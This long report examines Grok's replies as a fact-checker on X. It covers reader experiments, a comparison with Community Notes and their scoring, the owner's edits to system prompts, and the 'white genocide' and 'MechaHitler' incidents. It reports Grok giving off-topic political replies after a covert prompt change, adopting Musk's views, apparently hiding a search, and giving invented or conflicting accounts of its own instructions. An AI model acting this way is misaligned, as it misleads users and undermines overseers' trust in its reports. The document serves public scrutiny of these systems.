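Perplexity's answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because "Is this true?" could mean either "Are the numbers right?" or "Do they prove the point?" A post can quote a survey correctly and draw a conclusion that the survey doesn't support, so the answer may be yes to the first question and no to the second. This survey leaves out children in towns and cities, so it can't show which state educates its children better overall.

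In a thread, an answer to a narrow question can look like a fact-check of the whole post, especially in a screenshot. A reader who saw only Grok's reply to the first user would have no reason to suspect that a more detailed question could lead Grok to mention the survey's limits.

The Quint found a similar problem in Grok's replies about the education of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. When asked directly, Grok described a controversy and wrote that two universities had been unable to confirm his degree. When another user asked why Modi reads from a teleprompter despite being educated, Grok affirmed that he has two degrees in political science. The second question included the premise that Modi is educated, and Grok accepted it. Users can include such premises on purpose, but they also do so by accident.

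Chatbots have less trouble with older claims that fact-checkers have already checked. For example, a misleadingly edited video seems to show the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi promising farmers a machine that turns potatoes into gold. Grok and Perplexity dismissed the claim, and Grok cited The Quint's fact-check.

### What verdicts do to readers' beliefs

Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 participants in the United States to test whether these verdicts change what people believe. They preregistered it, setting down their plan before collecting the data. Reading fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs noticeably more accurate, and the effects were about as large as those earlier studies found for professional fact-checks.

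Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they learned it came from Grok, but they did not split this way over fact-checks from Perplexity. X shows the account's name above every public reply, so the version of the experiment that named Grok is closer to what people see in a thread.

The experiment doesn't show why the name had this effect, but Musk's prominence in politics is one plausible reason. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) offers some support for this kind of explanation. In that study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy, and the chatbot was less persuasive when participants had first received a message portraying it as politically biased.

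Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 participants for *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. They found that fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones when a label disclosed that AI was involved, which suggests that readers don't necessarily distrust AI in general.

Fact-checking labels may even work better on some readers when they are attributed to AI. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed invented social media posts to Republicans. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Labels attributed to AI reduced participants' engagement with false posts more than labels attributed to independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. But the effects were small. Taken together, labels of all kinds lowered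 engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found less encouraging results in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. The language model they tested correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make readers any better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by people did. Chae and Tewksbury tested the effect of telling readers that AI was involved, whereas DeVerna and colleagues tested fact-checks that a model wrote, including its mistakes and hedges. That may explain part of the difference in results, and models have also improved a great deal since 2023.

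Researchers showed the fact-checks to participants in these experiments, but few people see a typical public reply on X. Wack and Warren also did not observe whether the people who asked Grok believed its answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a verdict can affect someone who reads it than of how much Grok changes beliefs across the platform. If readers trust a wrong verdict as much as a correct one, replies that called the fake airport video real could have misled them.

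### Corrections through Grok and corrections by people

Caramancion compared how much hostility was attracted by 50 corrections that people wrote themselves and 50 made through Grok. All were replies to posts on X that repeated well-known false claims. The corrections covered five topics, with 10 of each kind per topic: election denial, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change, and mass shootings that conspiracy theorists call staged.

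Caramancion recorded whether anyone personally attacked the user within 24 hours of each correction. Of the 50 corrections that people wrote themselves, 36 (72%) drew a personal attack, compared with none of the 50 made through Grok. Among the corrections people wrote themselves, the rate was highest for vaccines, at nine out of ten, and lowest for climate change and for immigration and crime, at six out of ten each.

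A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample. But the true rate for Grok may not be zero. If 6% of all such corrections drew an attack, a random sample of 50 would still include no attacks about one time in twenty.

The two groups differed in more than who made the correction. The Grok group included people who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true, and asking a question may provoke less anger than telling someone they are wrong. People who tag Grok may also be calmer, or choose less heated threads. The study can't separate these explanations because Caramancion did not assign people to use Grok.

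How the study chose replies could also have widened the gap. It included only corrections that had received at least one reply. When a user tags Grok, Grok's answer may be that reply, and if such answers counted, some of the Grok corrections may have had no human response. The study also counted only abuse of the person who made the correction as an attack, so it would have left out insults aimed at Grok.

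The study measured hostility toward the person making the correction, but not whether Grok's verdicts were accurate or whether the posters being corrected accepted them. If Grok wrongly called a post false, the user who asked for the fact-check might avoid abuse while the poster had to defend a true statement in front of their followers.

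## Community Notes and Grok on the same posts

X already used Community Notes to correct posts publicly before it let users tag Grok. A displayed note appears directly beneath the post, so later readers see it without opening the replies, where Grok's answers are. But volunteers write the notes, which can appear only after others rate them, and most never appear.

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Indicator reported that almost 1.3 million people had enrolled by October 2025 and more than 280,000 of them had written at least one note. It also reported that roughly 90% of notes are never published.

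### How X decides which notes to display

Community Notes uses bridging, which selects content that people with opposing views both approve of. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the program's makers recalls wanting people who normally disagree to find notes on polarizing topics such as COVID-19 helpful. A majority vote wouldn't achieve this, because the larger or more active side would win.

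X instead uses a statistical model that tries to explain every rating. A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the model predicts that number with a formula that *Understanding Birdwatch* explains term by term:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the general average, or how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater.
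- iₙ is the quality of the note, meaning the approval that the other terms can't account for.
- fᵤ · fₙ is the match of viewpoints. It is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

The model isn't given raters' political views. It estimates all the terms together from the record of who rated which notes, so people who tend to approve of the same notes get similar values of fᵤ. In practice these values closely follow political ideology, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

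Whether X displays a note then depends mainly on iₙ. The basic threshold is 0.40, according to X's documentation, but further rules can hold back a note that reaches it.

Suppose two contributors write notes under Anna's post about Councillor Dahl. One writes, "Dahl fought for this library. The post is a smear." The other writes, "Dahl proposed keeping the library open. When that failed, she voted for the budget that closed it," and links to the council minutes. Ten people rate both notes. Eight usually approve of notes that favor Dahl's party (fᵤ = 1), and two usually reject them (fᵤ = −1). All ten have average leniency (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.3.

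| | "The post is a smear" | "Dahl proposed keeping the library open" |
|---|---|---|
| Eight raters on Dahl's side | All helpful (average 1) | Six helpful, two not (average 0.75) |
| Two raters on the other side | Both not helpful (average 0) | One helpful, one somewhat (average 0.75) |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Lean of the note, fₙ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Quality of the note, iₙ | 0.20 | 0.45 |
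| Reaches 0.40 | No | Yes |

For the first note, the values must satisfy 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for Dahl's side and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the other. Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for fₙ. The model therefore attributes most of the enthusiasm for this note to shared politics. Both sides gave the second note the same average, so politics explains none of its approval and iₙ is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. That is high enough for the second note to pass, even though its average rating is lower than the first note's.

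Real notes with only ten ratings would score lower than this. Li and Bakker point out that X's software pulls every note's score, iₙ, toward zero with a fixed force, which ratings have to overcome. If that force had the weight of five ratings, a note that would otherwise score 0.45 would score about 0.45 × 10/15 = 0.30 after ten ratings and 0.45 × 100/105 = 0.43 after a hundred. A good note that few people rate can therefore stay hidden.

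Requiring agreement also makes it easier to block a note than to promote one. If both raters on the other side had called the second note "not helpful", its quality would have dropped from 0.45 to 0.075. Columbia Journalism Review describes a conspiracy channel on Telegram, with more than 160,000 subscribers, that asked its followers to vote down a note under one of its posts on X. About a day later the note had lost its helpful status. The timing suggests that the campaign caused the change but doesn't prove it.

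The notes that pass tend to be good. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an evaluation in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But it also cites findings that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one, and that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement was over. The delays can be worse in emergencies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

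### Thirty answers for every post with a note

Wack and Warren compared Grok and Community Notes on the same posts. They started with their 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and removed those about deleted posts and those about replies, which rarely get notes. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. They then matched the posts to X's public record of Community Notes from 1 October, which gave every post at least seven months to receive a note.

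Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the posts, but only 968 posts (3.3%) had a displayed note. Wack and Warren recovered 30,390 answers from Grok on the same set of posts. Some posts drew several requests, and Grok answered at least one request on 24,439 posts, about 25 times as many as had a displayed note.

The ratio is very different when measured in views. Mei and colleagues found a median of 39,304 views for the posts that opened threads and a mean of 147 for Grok's replies. If a note appears on such a post with a fifth of its views still to come, the note would be shown in about 7,900 views. Thirty Grok replies would get about 4,400 views in total. The comparison is rough because engagement is not the same as views and the figures come from different samples. It probably understates the reach of notes, since posts with displayed notes are more popular than most. Notes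 were displayed on 0.1% of posts in the bottom fifth by likes and 6.2% of posts in the top fifth.

Notes are also easier to check. Contributors are expected to cite sources, while fewer than a third of Grok's answers in this sample did.

Community Notes and Grok tend to agree. A displayed note appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. But 152 posts that Grok judged true had a displayed note flagging them as misleading. Wack and Warren had a language model classify the 171 notes on these posts, without a human check. Of these notes, 57.3% contradicted the post's central claim, so Grok and the raters directly disagreed. Another 37.4% did not dispute the central claim but objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail.

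Those notes resemble the second note about Dahl, which supplies the missing amendment without calling Anna's claim false.

### How much sooner Grok answers

Bobek and colleagues made a similar comparison for the spring of 2025, using 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about for any reason. Contributors had written notes on 4.9% of them. Among posts that someone had asked Grok to verify, about 10% had a note and 2.2% had one that raters found helpful.

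The median delay between a post and its first helpful note was 21 hours. Grok responded within a few minutes, but it can't answer until somebody asks. Requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post, later than any other kind of request. In practice, Grok's answers therefore came about 15 hours sooner than the notes.

Wack and Warren measured the gap for each post and found a shorter one than Bobek and colleagues, who compared medians for different groups of posts. When X eventually displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Of these notes, 82.7% were up within a day of that request, and only 5.7% were visible before it. Because the studies used different methods, the shorter gap is weak evidence that notes have become faster.

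Writing the notes takes up little of this time. In the 2026 sample, the median first note came half an hour after the first request to Grok, and 45.5% of first notes came before that request. Most of the remaining delay came from waiting for enough raters to agree.

### Posts that turn out to be true

Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. With mixed verdicts and refusals included, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false. The real share could differ, since the comparison with professional fact-checkers showed that Grok makes errors. When Wack and Warren adjusted the figures for individual requests using a second model's verdicts, they got 50.2%, plus or minus about four percentage points.

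Roughly half of the posts that people doubted enough to ask about may therefore have been accurate, but Community Notes has no way to display a note saying so. Each contributor has to classify a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Contributors wrote 2,981 "not misleading" notes on the posts in the sample, more than a quarter of all notes on those posts, and X displayed none of them. Wack and Warren found the reason in the program's published code, which filters out notes that confirm a post, whatever their ratings, before it awards the status needed for display.

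X stopped giving these notes any status in March 2022 because raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them but never made them eligible for display, although its documentation includes plans to do so. Raters in the 2026 sample seemed to like them, calling them helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post. These raw shares don't show how many of the confirming notes would have won approval from both sides.

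The rule is defensible because a note takes up space under a post, and readers may see little value in one that confirms what they already believed. Confirmation could also mislead, since a note endorsing Anna's claim about the vote would make her post look fairer to Dahl than it is.

But people can also be wrong to doubt a post, and without notes that confirm accurate posts, a reader has to guess why a post has no note. The post may be accurate, nobody may have checked it, or the raters may have disagreed. On these figures, a missing note is very weak evidence that a post is accurate, since 93% of the posts that Grok judged false had no displayed note.

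Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm claims. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of the verdicts in a collection of about 118,000 fact-checks were "true". The share was 73.7% for Wisconsin Watch, which, unlike the other outlets in the collection, answers questions that readers send in. Grok also takes whatever questions users ask. The difference is probably due more to who chooses the claims than to how strict the checkers are, because a journalist looking for something to debunk will usually pick a claim that seems false.

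Wack and Warren also asked 1,000 US adults in September 2026 how often they thought Grok judges the claims it is asked about to be true. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median answer was 45% to 54%, which matches Grok's record. This may reflect some familiarity with Grok, but someone with no idea would probably also pick the middle range. The answers do suggest that people don't expect Grok only to debunk claims. Wack and Warren did not ask whether respondents trusted the verdicts.

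### Does Grok replace notes?

Someone who doubts a post on X can request a Community Note or ask Grok. Grok nearly always answers sooner, so people may stop bothering with notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this in a working paper that Indicator reported on. They used data from the three months before Grok launched in threads to project participation in Community Notes without it, then compared the projection with the next three months. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Indicator did not report the size of the drop.

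The method depends on a projection from only three months, and anything else that changed in the spring of 2025 could also have contributed. The program had other problems too. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, looked for signs of disruption among contributors, and Mantzarlis later wrote in Indicator that they had found possible signs of fatigue. Musk had also accused the program of being "gamed by governments & legacy media", which probably discouraged volunteers.

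Yearly totals are consistent with a decline in 2025 but not a collapse. The public data that Wack and Warren compiled contain about 1.05 million notes from 2024 and 810,000 from 2025, a drop of 23%. Some drop was likely anyway after a US presidential election year. In the first nine months of 2026, contributors wrote about 877,000 notes, more than in all of 2025. But bots were writing many of the notes by then, so the number written by people may still have been falling.

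Bobek and colleagues favor the view that Grok complements Community Notes. After accounting for likes, replies and other features of a post, they found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about it and whether it received a note request or a helpful note. They also stress that few posts appear in both systems.

Their result is compatible with Zhou and Hou's. If Grok had drawn volunteers away from Community Notes altogether, every post on X would have become a little less likely to get a note, including posts that nobody asked Grok about. A comparison between posts could miss that effect entirely. The small overlap doesn't show whether Grok reduced the number of notes either, because nobody can count the notes people would have written without Grok. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether Grok affects the notes.

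Renault and colleagues also found that proposed notes fell substantially after Grok arrived, and suggested that chatbots may be "more of a substitute, rather than complement". They too said they had no evidence that Grok caused the fall. Grok has probably replaced some requests for notes, since asking it meets the same need faster. It is a poor replacement for a displayed note, because most readers of the post never see its answer to the person who asked.

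Losing notes could also make Grok worse. During the war between Israel and Iran, Grok gave better answers about the fake airport video once it had a Community Note to cite. But Grok doesn't always distinguish published notes from unapproved proposals. In October 2025, it told users that MSNBC had broadcast footage from 2017 as if it were new, citing a Community Note. The footage was new, and the note was only a proposal that had passed no checks, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. Columbia Journalism Review traced the note to an AI writer. Screenshots of it spread even though raters never approved it. Grok corrected itself two days later.

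### Notes that AI writes and people rate

Since 2025, X has let outside developers run bots that write Community Notes. The bots can write only about posts that enough users have flagged. X labels their notes as AI-created, and human raters decide which ones appear. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight bots wrote half of the notes displayed on X, as Indicator reported in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026).

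Li and Bakker built one such bot and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, wrote a note if it found enough evidence, and submitted the note to the ordinary rating process. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts.

Raters preferred the bot's notes overall. On the scale from 0 to 1, the bot's advantage was about 0.10 among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Bridging attributes part of the extra approval from one side to shared viewpoints, so that approval adds less to a note's quality score. The bot had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject close to the one where Grok makes many of its worst mistakes.

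Even so, X displayed only 13% of the bot's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The bot had to wait for users to flag a post, so people had often written a note first. Its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the scoring model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the bot's notes averaged slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. Both averages are well below the threshold, partly because this comparison left fewer ratings per note.

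AI writes Community Notes faster than people do, but its notes get a verdict only slightly sooner because rating is still the slow step. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI-written notes took 6.0 hours to get a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human-written ones.

In February 2026, X brought Grok into this process with a feature called Collaborative Notes. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. If raters reject the draft, Grok can write a new version that takes their suggestions into account. The process continues until a version's rating settles as helpful or two weeks pass without a change.

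*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts. Revision generally improved the notes, though not at every step. The largest improvements came when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Grok was most likely to accept suggestions that corrected facts, added context or criticized a source, and it rarely accepted subjective objections, such as the view that the post didn't warrant a note.

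People can find a mistake in a collaborative note while it is still a draft that ordinary readers haven't seen. An ordinary public reply from Grok gets no such review before it appears, so Anna can object only once it is in the thread.

The review also keeps most of these notes from appearing. X displayed them less often than notes written by people or bots alone, and their review took longer, largely because too few people rated them. Most of them were on posts that had no other note, though.

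## The South Africa replies of May 2025 and the owner's hand in the answers

All of Grok's public replies depend on a system prompt that the owner can change at any time. On 14 May 2025, a change to that prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, television and a puppy.

The phrase "white genocide" refers to a far-right conspiracy theory that non-white people are exterminating white people. In South Africa, its proponents point to murders of white farmers. A court there found in February 2025 that claims of a white genocide were untrue, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025). The subject was in the news because the United States had welcomed a group of white South Africans as refugees two days before the incident. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had also promoted the claim on X.

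### A puppy, a shortstop and the Pope

Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* describes a test on a puppy photo that the comedy writer Brian Stack had shared in 2024. Gizmodo replied to the photo with "@grok is this true?" Grok's answer began by calling the claim of a white genocide in South Africa "highly contested" and did not mention the dog. It gave murder figures from the police and from AfriForum, an Afrikaner campaign group, and concluded that the truth "remains unclear".

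Some users got an answer to their question first. When a baseball podcast asked about the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a shortstop for the Baltimore Orioles, Grok gave a figure for his season and then wrote several sentences about farm attacks, 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reports. Another user jokingly asked Grok to put a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers, according to Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa*. When someone asked where a landscape photo was taken, Grok said the question was probably unrelated to South Africa, then discussed farm attacks anyway.

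The replies also took different positions. In its reply to the podcast, Grok noted that mainstream analyses found "no conclusive evidence of genocide". But when a user asked "Are we f----d?", Grok described white genocide as something "I'm instructed to accept as real", according to the AI Incident Database.

Some requests still got ordinary answers, including Gizmodo's about a Time article and a famous joke post with a $3,600 candle budget. The known examples come from users and reporters who were looking for strange replies, so they can't show what share of that day's replies went wrong. The strange replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

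Two months earlier, Grok had contradicted Musk on this subject. On 24 March, Musk wrote that the "legacy media" never mention white genocide in South Africa. When a user asked Grok about the post, it answered that "no trustworthy sources" backed the claim of white genocide and that courts dismissed it "as unfounded", as quoted in Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Is Acting Up*. On 14 May, the same user asked whether anything had changed, and Grok replied that no credible evidence supported the claim.

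The new prompt made the subject come up where nobody had asked about it, but Grok still gave its old answer to at least one direct question, so the prompt did not simply reverse Grok's position.

### What the company changed

Before the company gave an explanation, two computer scientists told 404 Media that they suspected the system prompt, which is placed in front of every request and can affect any answer. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned that a more careful change to the model itself would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also considered the possibility that a fault in additional training had made the model overapply a new pattern.

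A prompt change would also explain the puppy reply. The model received a picture of a dog, the question "is this true?" and, apparently, a passage about South Africa. Only the passage contained a disputed claim, so the model may have taken "this" to mean that claim.

The company confirmed late on 15 May that someone had changed the prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the company's statement, which described an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The person who made the change had bypassed the company's review process. The company did not name that person or disclose the new wording.

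xAI promised to add checks that would stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub, where the public could "give feedback to every prompt change", according to the statement in IT-Online.

The company had given a similar explanation in February 2025, before Grok answered in threads. Users had found an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. The company reversed the change.

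Both explanations may be true. If so, an employee acting alone could change what Grok told everyone, and this happened twice in three months. People noticed the May change because the replies were absurd. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa could have lasted much longer, and Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler in this way.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's views

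An owner can also influence answers without instructing the model to favor anyone. When the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When asked whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)".

The company explained that Grok 4 treated itself as an AI with no opinion of its own, but identified the company as its maker and so searched for what the company or Musk might have said. Willison found that the company responded by adding a line to the prompt that requires answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok. The company also acknowledged that relying on Musk's views was wrong for a truth-seeking AI, according to The Decoder (2025).

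Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) calls the searches deliberate deception, partly because the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had noticed Grok trying to hide one. The company's account is at least as plausible, since it requires no secret instruction. But the effect on readers is much the same if Grok adopts whatever view it finds.

Willison could watch Grok run these searches in a private chat. A public reply contains only the finished text, so people in the thread would have no way of knowing if the @grok account had made the same kind of search.

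### The same questions under different prompts

The New York Times studied the effect of the owner's instructions more systematically in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API and repeated the questions with system prompts the company had introduced at different times. Because the questions stayed the same, the reporters could attribute changes in the answers largely to the instructions.

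One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect answers, it replied that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

Between those dates, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The July answer was about the number of incidents rather than deaths, so it doesn't strictly contradict the reply on X, but the two leave opposite impressions.

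By 11 July, the company's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The shift was especially clear on government and the economy, but answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, the first update after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July moved the answers significantly to the left, and the company reversed that shift within days.

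WBUR (2025) describes another change that followed a complaint from Musk. Grok had named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own concerns.

The Times's method shows the direction in which the instructions changed Grok's answers, but not how much they changed its replies in real threads, because the API test gave Grok no surrounding thread to respond to. The reporters also needed the exact wording of old prompts, and the company's published prompt history was incomplete that July.

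### Correcting a bias or adding one

Musk presents such changes as corrections. His complaint about legacy media implies that Grok had absorbed a left-wing slant from its sources, and that leaving it in place would not be neutral.

A Washington Post test in June 2026 found that ChatGPT showed a left-leaning bias 80% of the time and that Claude and Grok leaned left to varying degrees (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*). Grok still leaned left after a year of adjustments.

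The result is also a reason for caution about one of the Times's findings. The company sells businesses a version of Grok without the editorial instructions, and The Decoder describes that version's answers as much more neutral and similar to ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT leans left, resembling it doesn't prove that this version is neutral. But the two tests took place months apart and may have used quite different questions, so the result doesn't refute the finding.

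Critics reply that the company has gone well beyond restoring balance. Fortune (2025) reports that after the company told Grok to assume some media information was biased, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler describes many of Grok's new arguments about climate change as familiar denialist claims that don't deserve another hearing.

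Techdirt's main evidence is an exchange in which a user complained to Musk that Grok accepted that people are causing climate change, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that the far right commits more political violence than left-wing groups do. Musk described how hard it was to make Grok less "woke" without pushing it to the opposite extreme, and did not defend the answers. Techdirt takes his response as an admission that he counts accurate statements as bias. DiResta adds that Musk had accused Google of imposing its politics on its Gemini chatbot, and then appeared to be doing the same with Grok.

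The owner's case is stronger for questions of value than for questions of fact. People can reasonably disagree about how much a government should spend, and an owner may want Grok not to take a side. Whether human activity is warming the climate is a question of fact. In July 2025, the company told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". That instruction applies to both kinds of question, so it could make Grok more balanced on spending but less accurate on the climate.

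A newer test found that Grok strongly favored Republican candidates. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, used the API to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections, and told them not to hedge. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The ordinary chat apps refused to recommend anyone.

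A forced choice can make a small preference look like a large one, because a model that slightly favored Republicans in every race would choose them 100% of the time. Grok's preference also seems to depend on what it finds online. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. The owner could therefore influence its recommendations by choosing its sources as well as through the prompt.

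### Replies that contradict Musk

If the company wanted Grok to repeat Musk's opinions, it has had limited success. In January 2025, Grok told users that Musk was not a good person, citing reasons from misinformation to labor practices (Morris, 2025, *Is Elon Musk a good person?*). In May, Musk shared a post claiming that each white cross along a South African road represented a murdered white person. His post had 43 million views. Grok replied to a user that the crosses honored victims of all races.

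Grok was still criticizing Musk in public in November 2026. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes an exchange that began when Musk responded to a meme about slavery. A user asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes", quoted the account's posts about Hitler and Nazis, and added that Musk had replied to the account and shared its posts several times before.

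Musk's critics could cite an earlier reply in the same exchange. Musk had asked Grok whether the meme, which Landymore describes as playing down the Atlantic slave trade, was true, and Grok had called it "mostly accurate". A year earlier, Grok had praised Musk excessively. Journalists report such replies because they are striking, so the replies are a poor guide to how often Grok agrees with Musk. They do show that the owner is far from controlling every answer.

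### Grok's explanations of its own behavior

When a user asked Grok during the May incident why it was obsessed with white genocide, it replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to AFP's report in SpaceDaily. The next day, it told Straight Arrow News that the cause was a "technical glitch". The first answer was closer to the company's later account, but users could not have known that when they read it.

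A language model generates explanations of itself the same way it generates any other text, from its training and the material it has been given. That material includes the system prompt, so the model can sometimes repeat its instructions correctly, but it can also invent plausible ones. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the May change, and Platformer warned readers not to trust it. The company's confirmation that an instruction existed doesn't show that Grok quoted it accurately.

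Grok is even less reliable about events outside the conversation. In August 2025, X briefly suspended the @grok account. When the account returned, Grok gave users conflicting reasons for the suspension, including a technical fault and its own statements about Gaza. Musk called the suspension a dumb error and wrote that Grok didn't know the reason. The model had no record of the decision, so it could only guess or repeat what people on X were writing.

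Publishing a chatbot's system prompt can make a false account of its instructions look convincing. In July 2025, a user appeared to have extracted the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for the ordinary version. A text can therefore match a published prompt word for word without being the instructions the model received.

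### What the published prompts leave out

Published prompts do let outsiders check some things. After the company updated Grok's instructions over the July 4 weekend in 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quoted the new line telling Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. Researchers can also run a model with a published prompt and compare its answers with those it gives under a different one. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering, used the published prompt for Grok 4's private chat as its neutral baseline.

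That baseline already lets Grok ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question and instead pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". The instruction is public, but it doesn't specify which viewpoints count as non-partisan. That depends largely on how the company trained the model, which the prompt doesn't reveal.

The prompts also don't show which sources a search will return, or whether the system adds other text to a request. Begeek reported that researchers in the 2026 election test found extra instructions in some of Grok's requests that the person asking couldn't see. When the company publishes prompts by hand, a secret change like the one in May 2025 won't appear unless the person who made it also publishes it. Willison recommended that the public collection update automatically whenever the company puts a new prompt into use.

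The newest published prompt for the @grok account may no longer be the one it uses. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed the latest update to the whole prompt collection as 18 November 2025, though the company had since released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. It seems more likely that the company changed its instructions without publishing the new text than that it kept the same ones for almost ten months, because in July 2025 it changed them several times in ten days.

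## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler, mocked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users on X. The South Africa replies in May had mostly been absurd and off topic. The July replies often addressed what people had asked, but with hatred and obscenity that Grok sometimes seemed to pick up from surrounding posts.

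### From the announcement to the apology

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". "You should notice a difference when you ask Grok questions," he wrote, as quoted in PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). That weekend, the company published its instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, it updated some of the software behind the account. The worst replies appeared over the next 16 hours.

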